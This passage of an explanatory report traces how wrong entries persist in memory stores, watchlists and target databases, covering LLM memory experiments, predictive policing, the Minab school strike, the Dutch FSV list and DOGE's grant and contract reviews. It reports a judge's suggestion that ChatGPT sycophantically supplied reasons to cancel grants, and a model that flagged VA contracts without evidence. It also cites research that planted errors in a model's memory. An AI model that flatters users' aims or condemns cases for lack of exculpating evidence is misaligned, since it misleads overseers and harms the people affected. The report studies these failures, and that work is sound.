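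| How DeepSeek saw the past cases | A quarter flipped at random | A quarter flipped, chosen from the cases that rank highest in searches | Half flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stored | 18.3 | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| As stored, with an instruction to work out each decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 | 25.5 |
| With the decisions removed | 2.9 | 16.7 | 10.8 |
| Re-decided first (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 | 3.9 to 9.8 |

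By this measure, re-deciding removed at least two-thirds of the damage. The instruction did almost nothing when the errors were in the cases that are easiest to find by search. Simply deleting the decisions takes no extra effort, and it worked about as well as re-deciding when the errors were random.

Past cases are useful even when some of them were decided wrongly. On 44 requests with a clear answer, DeepSeek was right 94.7% of the time when a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong, compared with 89.4% when it saw no past cases.

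The test also favoured the repair, because DeepSeek had itself confirmed 288 of the 468 original decisions and so was likely to reach them again, and because all the stored facts were true. Lindqvist's stored file contains a false statement. A model that re-decides her case from "undeclared wages, 14 months" will call it fraud again, giving the office another confirmation of its mistaken decision.

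### Saving the new verdict

Yao and colleagues did not put DeepSeek's verdicts back into the store. Xiong, Lin and colleagues tested that step in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) with three *agents*, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. All three tended to copy the outcome of a stored task that resembled the new one.

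| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every result was worse than saving nothing, clearly so for the first two agents. Letting a model decide what to save helped greatly with hospital records, but the driving agent did worse than if it had saved nothing. The best results came from comparing each answer with the correct one, which stood in for a careful human reviewer, but a welfare office rarely knows the correct answer when it closes a case.

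Deleting a wrong entry may not stop the error from returning. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that draw general rules from their past tasks and store them. An agent that follows a faulty rule leaves records of what it did. If someone deletes the rule, the agent can derive it again from those records, which the paper calls *error reproduction*. In four comparisons, agents that discarded each rule after use succeeded more often than agents that kept their rules, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. These results don't show how often a deleted error came back.

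If Lindqvist wins an appeal and the office deletes her case, the verdict on the claimant from the hotel payroll will stay in the store. The office needs a log of which past cases the model saw for each decision to find that verdict. Asking the model is unlikely to help. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of a Qwen model, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the distorted record. When the model had to diagnose such a failure without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of cases.

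Even without a store of past decisions, a model can be influenced by its own recent verdicts if an office sends it many entries in one conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models a series of earlier questions and answers in which 90% of the answers were "yes" or 90% were "no". This moved the next verdict towards the majority answer by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much when the model was unsure about the item. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. Yao and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction after three earlier decisions, but it could have been due to chance. Starting a new conversation for each entry, as Temkit recommends, avoids a shift in either direction.

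### How a loop preserves an old mistake

Past decisions can also determine where an office looks next. Suppose the welfare office reviews 1,000 claimants a year across two towns, Northam and Southam, and 5% of claimants in each town hide income. The office has recorded 60 frauds in Northam and 40 in Southam, only because a former manager searched harder in Northam. It divides its reviews between the towns in proportion to those records.

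| | Northam | Southam |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds on record at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Reviews in the first year | 600 | 400 |
| Frauds found in the first year | 30 | 20 |
| Frauds on record after one year | 90 | 60 |
| Frauds on record after ten years | 360 | 240 |

Although every new finding is correct, the office never learns that the towns are alike, and after ten years it has six times as much evidence that they differ.

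In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this problem mathematically for software that decides where police should patrol. Such software makes its own list of places rather than checking someone else's, but it learns from records that its choices helped to create. In their model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, with probabilities that depend on the crimes recorded in each so far. If the districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split depends on the starting records and chance. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the district with the higher rate, because more patrols lead to more recorded crimes, which lead to more patrols.

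The runaway can be very slow. In the simplest version of the model, starting with 100 records per district, the district with the 11% rate would need more than 130,000 visits to reach even 60% of patrols. The runaway is faster when crime rates differ more or old records expire. In a simulation based on drug use in Oakland, California, two districts began with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%.

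### Records that were wrong from the start

Ensign and colleagues assumed that police record crime accurately. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examines places where police had not. It covers 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under official investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or illegal practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the predictive systems.

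Their strongest example is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. The version made public in 2017 covered 398,684 people. Most of its inputs came from arrests rather than convictions, so an unlawful arrest could raise someone's score. Police then watched high scorers more closely. An evaluation by the research organisation RAND found that people on the list were 50% more likely than similar people to have a contact card, the form officers fill in after a street stop.

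Richardson and colleagues also point out that court-ordered reforms change what officers do but rarely clean up the records they have already made. A police force can therefore stop making unlawful arrests and still use software trained on records of those arrests. The evidence for this is partly indirect, because secrecy about the systems often kept the researchers from tracing a particular prediction back to bad records.

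Simulations do not all show the same pattern. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) modelled 300 days of policing in Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They compared predictive policing with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods. The feedback loop doesn't need a sophisticated model, and which neighbourhoods are over-policed depends on the local records.

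### When such a loop corrects itself

A wrong decision in a store eventually stops spreading if each error causes fewer than one further error on average. Suppose each wrong decision is retrieved for ten later files and causes an error in one in twenty of them. The first wrong decision then causes half an error on average, which causes a quarter, and so on, for a total of about one further error. If the rate is three in twenty, each error causes 1.5 more on average, and the number of new errors grows with every round.

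Ensign and colleagues show two ways to correct a loop in which past findings determine where police look next. Police can choose districts at random, or they can give each finding less weight the more often they visit the district where they made it. Either way, the records settle at the true rates. With the second method, the office in the two-town example would divide 30 frauds by 600 reviews and 20 by 400, get 5% for both towns, and split its reviews equally.

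Information that doesn't depend on the system's choices also helps, but only partly. When Ensign and colleagues gave crimes reported by residents the same weight as crimes found by patrols, their formula put the first Oakland district's long-run share at about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. This result assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported less had fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate. Appeals at the welfare office have a similar weakness. They can expose a wrong finding of fraud if the claimant knows how to challenge it, but they don't expose payments made in error, because the recipients don't appeal.

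The office could also reinvestigate some closed cases. If it picks only those that its model scores as doubtful, it may never find the errors the model is confident about. In a related result about comparing services, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when a model's scores decide which cases people audit, a simple estimate can stay wrong however many audits they do, unless the calculation corrects for that selection. A random sample avoids this problem, provided the investigators go back to original sources such as the identity register.

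## Military target lists and the Minab school strike

A correct entry on a target list can become outdated before anyone uses it. The US military once correctly recorded a building in Minab, a city in southern Iran, as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building later became the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, but the record stayed the same. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the school with children and teachers inside. US officers had used AI software to plan their strikes, and people familiar with the case disagree about how much the software contributed to the error.

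### From a database entry to a strike

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of places that US forces might attack. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) explains that each place has a number, and that one agency is responsible for keeping the information under it current. The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule.

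An entry in the database is only a possible target. In *target development*, analysts and military planners turn it into something a commander can approve, with coordinates and a description. The New York Times (2026) reports that officers should compare old DIA information with newer satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The next step, *target vetting*, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but commanders may skip it. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, ordered it.

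Lawyers then review the target, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. The laws of war require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). For targets chosen in advance, reviewers also take a last look 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

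The military also keeps *no-strike lists* of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that updated them, says in the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that his colleagues knew the lists were out of date. He says the updating stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. If the Minab school was missing from the no-strike list, that omission helped its mistaken listing as a target go uncorrected.

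### What Maven and Claude added

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports in one program that officers use to plan strikes. The Washington Post reported that during the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said publicly that AI tools helped his staff sift data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions.

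At the time, Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Reports differ on what Claude did. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times reports that it helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude may therefore have added information to existing entries in some parts of the campaign and proposed new ones in others.

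AI seems more likely to have enriched or ranked the entry for the building in Minab than to have found the target. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the US had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Albergotti also reports that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and a naval base is neither. AI may also have played no part in this entry. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from the DIA's data, and copying a location from a database doesn't require AI.

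### How the school stayed on the list

In 2013 the building and the base stood in one compound. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence separated them by 2016. The watchtowers near the building had also been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and the walls painted blue and pink. The Washington Post reported that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

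Bloomberg reported that in 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike and that the people developing targets did not know. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

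The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the target was seven years old. If so, the age of the images cannot fully explain the mistake, because images from 2019 would have shown a fence at least three years old and a play area that had been there for two. Someone must have failed to recognise what the images showed or to compare them with the label.

Shortly before the war, senior Pentagon leaders pressed their staff for targets, three sources told CNN. A summary of CNN's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), adds that analysts ran short of time and first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other urgent threats. Many less urgent entries, including the one for Minab, were not updated. Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. Two of the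 sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

The DIA's data still labelled the school a military target when Central Command received it. On the morning of 28 February, after the first bombs fell on Tehran, teachers in Minab telephoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Witnesses said the first missile hit at about 11:15 to 11:20, after some parents had arrived. A second followed within a minute or so, and there may have been a third.

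Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian casualties, identified victims by name from local reports, interviews and family relationships.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN relays them | 182 | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
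| Airwars, October | at least 157 | at least 123 |

The figure of 168 has changed meaning from one source to another. Some reports give it as the number of children killed, and others as the total number of dead. The prosecutor treated it as an earlier total and lowered it to 156. Airwars uses 168 as the upper end of its range. Its lower figure is the best supported because it is based on victims' names.

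### Whether people or AI made the error

In the first accounts, sources blamed human error for the strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had considered whether AI models or other software caused the mistake. The officials thought this unlikely and described the mistake as a common kind of human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti reported a similar view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said people had built the target list, overlooked changes in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

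In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites the Bloomberg report, in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site and too little time.

These accounts are compatible. The officials quoted in March were mainly explaining where the false entry came from, and analysts had left it uncorrected for years before the military used Claude. Bloomberg's sources were also explaining why nobody stopped it, and they had the advantage of speaking after the investigator submitted a first report in April. But "heavy reliance on AI" could mean that officers trusted a summary or ranking because software had produced it, which would be error laundering by an AI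 system. It could also mean only that Maven helped them prepare more targets than analysts could review, which would be rushed human approval.

Palantir and Anthropic have added little information. Both declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. Palantir has since said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA. Amnesty accused him of shifting blame to the military. His uncertainty is believable, because Anthropic's lawyers cited press reports when they argued in court that the Pentagon had used the company's tools in the attack.

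Public evidence shows that the school had been separate from the base for about a decade and that the strike killed more than 150 people. A video verified by The New York Times shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and the United States was the only country in the war that used Tomahawks. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Together, these are strong evidence of US responsibility, although President Trump has said he does not think the US did it.

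The explanation of how the school became a target, including the DIA's label, the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings and the reliance on AI, comes almost entirely from unnamed officials. Several news organisations reported overlapping details, but they may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation. Central Command has had a version since April, and a US official told CNN that it needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Other sources told CNN that commanders had not ordered the standard DIA review of all the intelligence about the strike, while the official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the findings were still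 unreleased on 26 November.

### Why a careful reader could miss it

A record is *old* if nobody has updated it for a long time, and *stale* if it is no longer true. A checker can use a record's date, if it has one, to detect that the record is old, but must compare the record with something newer to detect that it is stale.

Suppose an officer had given Claude the Minab file and asked whether the building was a valid target. The file described a Guard naval facility and, as far as anyone has reported, did not contain the analyst's note. Claude could have found the coordinates, label and description consistent and accurately summarized an outdated description. A more capable model or a blind check would have had the same problem.

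The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that software can flag old data and prompt users to obtain new imagery. It therefore regards the use of old data as a preventable failure, and argues that not setting up these functions properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. But a warning about age does not show which entries are out of date. Military bases seldom become schools, so most ten-year-old entries for bases are probably still right, and officers who see the same warning on hundreds of them learn little about any one. The warning helps only if someone then obtains new information, and CNN's sources say commanders skipped that step.

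Adding reviewers offers little protection if the target developer, the lawyer, the commander and the language model all rely on the same database, because their approvals add no evidence that the database is right.

Outdated information can get past reviewers without any AI. In 1999, according to The New York Times, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site and ordered a strike. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. Because the planners trusted a check that had not happened, this was error laundering without the AI. The reports on Minab show that the error survived repeated reviews, but not that an AI confirmation made anyone trust it more.

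### Whether a web search would have caught it

Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite imagery "or, simply, an internet search could have forestalled the disaster". There is good evidence for the first part of this claim, that the information was available. The play area was on Google Earth, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. These sources were independent of the military's database, so they could contradict it.

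Whether a search would have found the school depends on what the searcher asked. A model told to confirm that the Revolutionary Guard had a naval base in Minab would have found one, because the base was next to the school. That true answer would have made the false entry seem more credible. It would have been much better to ask whether there was a school, clinic or mosque at the coordinates. Journalists found the school after the strike, but they already knew what they were looking for, so a routine check would have been less likely to succeed.

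A lookup at every target would also raise many flags. In an invented example, 30 entries on a list of 3,000 are schools or clinics that the military has wrongly recorded as bases. A map lookup flags 300 entries, including 25 of those 30. Analysts would find one wrong entry for every 12 flags they examined, which is far more efficient than refreshing all 3,000 entries. Many of the other 275 flags would also be useful, since a real base beside a school requires extra care. The lookup would miss five wrong entries, so officers would have to remember that a school may be present even if the map doesn't show one.

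Sending the coordinates of planned targets to a public website could reveal the plan, so the military would need its own copy of the map data. Somebody would also have to act on the result. An analyst had already found the school in 2019, and the databases displayed warnings. A message reading "primary school at this location" is harder to dismiss than a general warning about old data, so a lookup would probably have helped. It would not have saved anyone if the message had appeared in another tool that the people approving targets never opened, or if they had bypassed it as they reportedly bypassed the other warnings.

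### What changed afterwards

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* relays a Bloomberg report that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more publicly available information to the process and tightened its rules for refreshing targets before a strike.

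These changes make Maven a full checker, because it is now meant to test whether entries are correct as well as rank or describe them. The added public information is probably the most valuable part, because without it Maven would be re-examining the same records that misled everyone else. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the early Maven programme, told The Washington Post that "feeding current and accurate data into your model is your biggest challenge".

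Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a building as a school, the database still lists the building as a military facility until a person changes the entry. An officer using Maven may see the flag, but someone using the database through another program may not. The next war plan may then start from the same false entry, which is how the analyst's 2019 note failed.

The restriction makes sense because a model that could rewrite the database might turn a correct entry into a false one, and every later reviewer would then rely on the mistake. A safer arrangement would send each flag to the agency responsible for the entry, block the target until someone there answers, and record the answer in the database.

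### Early Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars published jointly with The Intercept, looked at Somalia for evidence on the broader question of whether AI makes targeting safer overall. It compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there in the two years before and the two years after the US military introduced an early version of Maven in December 2017. That date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from The Intercept's version.

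| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the first period had only 64 strikes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

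Other changes could also explain the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these factors and concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This is a reasonable answer to people who say it did, but it is not evidence that Maven caused the deaths. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

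The early Maven also looked for new targets rather than checking existing ones. It used *computer vision*, software that recognises objects in images, to find people and vehicles in drone video. In a 2019 raid in Syria, it detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat later said that he lost an arm and that two friends died. He described them all as farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. In Syria the software supplied a new possible target for people to check, whereas people had supplied the Minab target years before.

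A better test of Maven's effect would compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules of engagement. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outside researchers cannot make that comparison.

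## Fraud flags and watchlists

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority (the Belastingdienst) kept a list much like the welfare office's, called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Staff used it to record people who had committed tax or benefit fraud and people who might have. No language model checked the list, so the case shows only how errors spread once an organisation starts relying on the list's entries. The Dutch data protection authority (the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reported its investigation of the list in *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021).

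FSV eventually held 542,284 records on at least 244,273 people, some of them children, and on about 30,000 business owners. When the regulator's chairman announced a fine, he gave a figure of 270,000 people (AP, 2022), which is probably the sum of the two groups.

### How people got onto the Dutch list

Some records began as tips from neighbours, anonymous callers, police forces or town councils. Others came from the tax authority's own selection rules, which picked out suspicious benefit claims and tax returns with unusual deductions, such as those for medical or study costs. Records about suspicious returns and claims made up 71% of the total. Software applying selection rules therefore proposed many of the names, but staff examined the selected cases by hand.

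Staff loaded the selected tax returns into FSV in bulk and by default ticked a box marked "fraud". An employee told the regulator that about 80% of the returns they handled needed correcting, because people could not prove the costs they had claimed. The employee said the team had assumed the tick would have no consequences, and conceded that a wrong return is not necessarily fraud. At that rate, about 200 of every 1,000 people marked this way had filed returns that needed no correction, and some of the other 800 had presumably made honest mistakes. The benefits branch sometimes ticked the box before finishing its investigation, when a tip looked clear enough. The tick appeared on 46.9% of the records about returns and claims, or roughly 181,000.

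The offices for private taxpayers and smaller businesses recorded nearly every outside tip but investigated only some. One employee said that when someone reports a neighbour's big car, staff think nine times out of ten that the tip is untrue. They still recorded such tips to note their arrival. Another 45,735 records were requests from other authorities, such as town councils and the police, for information about someone. FSV also contained an estimated 1,500 victims of fraud.

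### How the suspicion stayed and spread

When those two offices investigated someone and found no fraud, they generally did not record the result in FSV, so the suspicion stayed on the list. Similarly, the analyst's note about the school in Minab never reached the database that other people relied on.

Whenever staff added a record about someone, FSV showed how often that person's citizen number already appeared. An internal assessment explained that one tip counts for nothing, but two can justify a closer look. That holds only if the two records are independent. A jealous neighbour can write twice, and a second record might only mean that a town council had asked a question. Staff often couldn't tell whether records were independent, because about 100,000 had come from older systems without a traceable origin, and many newer ones gave the source as "other".

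The tax authority also used FSV for purposes that had little to do with the original tip. Staff could consult it when they collected debts, set penalties or decided whether someone qualified for a personal payment plan. Appearing in FSV was a risk indicator in three models used to find problems in VAT returns. In 2013 the authority took the first data for its benefits risk model from FSV. As a result, suspicions that had come partly from selection rules helped determine who was checked next.

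The people on the list could not easily correct it, because most did not know they were on it. An internal privacy scan found problems in April 2018, and a fuller assessment in November 2019 concluded that the authority should replace the system. The authority switched FSV off on 27 February 2020, after journalists began asking questions, and the press revealed the list within two days. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* lists a fine of €3.7 million for six violations.

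Switching off the database did not remove the copies that staff had exported to spreadsheets, and the system had kept no log of who exported them. The tax authority (Belastingdienst) reported in *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (2024) that its staff had e-mailed FSV information on 510 people to outside organisations. It found no effects on those people at the organisations concerned, but could not rule out that staff had shared more.

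R. Lindqvist's problem was mistaken identity. FSV had a different weakness. Every record carried a citizen number, so a record could pass an identity check even if the accusation in it was unproven. A checker would have needed the results of the investigations, which two of the three main offices left out.

### The childcare benefits scandal

In the childcare benefits scandal, the same tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments. The regulator fined it €2.75 million for its use of data on applicants' dual nationality. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, the regulator called this use unlawful and discriminatory. GDPR Enforcement Tracker adds that the authority used the data to assess applications, fight organised fraud and classify applicants automatically in its risk system.

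That risk system was an automated scoring model that selected people for suspicion, not a language model reviewing a list. The error was also different, because it lay in treating an applicant's second nationality as relevant to fraud. The nationality itself could be accurate, and a checker that compared it with the population register would have confirmed it. Checking entries one at a time cannot reveal a bad criterion, because every entry may meet it.

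### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

US officials gave a list to a language model in 2025. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives and museums, had rated grants for their involvement in diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the Trump administration opposed. Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, then did their own review of grants awarded under President Biden.

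Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of 1,162 grants. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which sued over the cancellations, lists the court exhibits on its website. According to ACLS (2026), Fox asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation.

ChatGPT labelled a list that officials had supplied. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found that its answers relied only on the short descriptions. The staff's ratings therefore apparently did not affect the check. It was still not a good check, because the prompt did not define DEI and the words "at all" invited a "yes" for almost any project about people. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and for a book about American women in Paris. It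 also labelled a history of plastics in buildings as DEI, on the grounds that the industry had influenced municipal officials. Fortune (2026) reported that DOGE cancelled a grant of about $350,000 for heating and cooling equipment as DEI.

Judge Colleen McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please the users. That would be sycophancy. Her evidence was the poor quality of the reasons, but the published prompt does not mention cancelling grants. The broad question is enough to explain the answers about the Uyghurs and about women in Paris, but it explains the answer about plastics less well, because that reason has no visible connection to DEI.

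Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings in one list, which marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a short "DEI Rationale". If the staff had flagged a grant as at risk of promoting DEI or "gender ideology", he marked it as involving DEI. When a flag from either reviewer is enough, a second reviewer can add grants to the list but can't remove any. If two independent reviewers each wrongly flagged 10% of sound grants, together they would flag 19% of them.

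The agency's acting head, Michael McDonald, received the list without being told that ChatGPT had written reasons for it, but he noticed that some of the reasons made no sense. On 1 April 2025 he asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and McDonald had no power to act on the errors he had found. The written reasons had helped him find those errors, which is an argument for asking a model to give reasons.

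ChatGPT may have supplied reasons for decisions that DOGE would have made without it. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 awarded under Biden, or fewer than 3%. A review with so few exceptions can't have depended heavily on the merits of each case, and the court found that DOGE had also selected grants by keyword and because the previous administration had awarded them.

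The process became public only because grant recipients sued. The official record the government first gave the court had 27 documents, none of them written at the time to explain how the grants were chosen. The court ordered the government to produce more, and lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath in January 2026. On 7 May the court ruled the cancellations unlawful on grounds of free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority, and ordered the government to rescind them. The government appealed in July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

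### When missing information counts against an entry

Another DOGE employee, the software engineer Sahil Lavingia, used a language model to make a list of Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts to cut, and people were then supposed to check the list. ProPublica obtained the code and published an analysis of the prompts.

The model classified each contract as "munchable" or not, meaning whether the VA could cancel it. It received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. It also extracted each contract's value from the text, although a public database already held the figures. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected such errors.

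One contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model marked every detail it needed as "not found" but still flagged the contract, on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. In effect, the model flagged a contract unless it found evidence to clear it. A welfare office that did this would treat R. Lindqvist as guilty because her file contained no proof that someone else had earned the wages.

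ProPublica found that every clarification added to the prompt because of past errors dealt with cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Developers who correct only omissions will tend to increase the number of wrong inclusions with each revision, while thinking the tool is improving.

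The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA had cancelled about 600 when the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) described the case, though the tool may not have caused all of those cancellations. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. VA employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, staff sometimes had only hours, and 255 characters, to defend a contract.

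### A form filled in backwards

A single wrong entry can do lasting damage without any AI. In November 2004, FBI agent Kevin Kelley filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. According to a Just Security article by an expert witness for Ibrahim, the form asked agents to tick the lists on which a person should *not* appear. Kelley filled it in the opposite way, which put her on the no-fly list.

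*Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, a January 2014 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the consequences. Officers detained Ibrahim at San Francisco airport on 2 January 2005. The authorities later let her fly, but the government revoked her student visa and she could not return to the United States. Her name went into the Terrorist Screening Database, the government's central watchlist. Because that database supplies other agencies, officials who had never seen Kelley's form could act on it.

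Judge William Alsup found that Kelley had completed the form "exactly the opposite way from the instructions", according to Courthouse News. If Kelley reversed every box, he also left her off the lists he meant to use. A clerk or program checking the form for completeness would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, the checker would have needed to see Kelley's case notes or ask him which lists he meant.

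Nobody seems to have asked Kelley about his mistake for almost nine years. He learned of it only when lawyers questioned him under oath for the lawsuit, according to Techdirt's *Court Says FBI Agent's Wrong Checkmark Put Woman On No Fly List* (2014). The government conceded that Ibrahim posed no threat to national security.

How much of her trouble came from the wrong ticks is less clear. Kelley did intend to nominate her to some lists, whose names are redacted in the public version of the ruling. Officials who later refused her a visa might have relied partly on information that he had meant to record. Her case was still unusually easy to resolve, because Kelley admitted an obvious slip. A Just Security article predicted that courts would face harder questions about what protection people should have when they contest a secret listing that involved no such slip.

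### How a name becomes an alert

Ibrahim was on the list, but many travellers and bank customers have trouble only because their names resemble a listed name. Banks check their customers and payments against *sanctions lists*, which name people and companies the banks must not do business with. They usually use *fuzzy matching*, which finds similar names as well as identical ones.

The program first puts names into a standard form, for instance by removing accents and changing capitals to lowercase, then scores how alike they are. One simple method counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other, divides by the length of the longer name, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose a sanctions list includes a man called Sergei Orlov, whose passport, issued in another country, spells his name Serguey Orloff. The two spellings are four changes apart, and the longer one has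 14 characters including the space, so the similarity is 1 − 4/14, or 71%. An unrelated customer called Sergei Orlin is only two changes away from the listed name, and both names have 12 characters, so the similarity is 83%.

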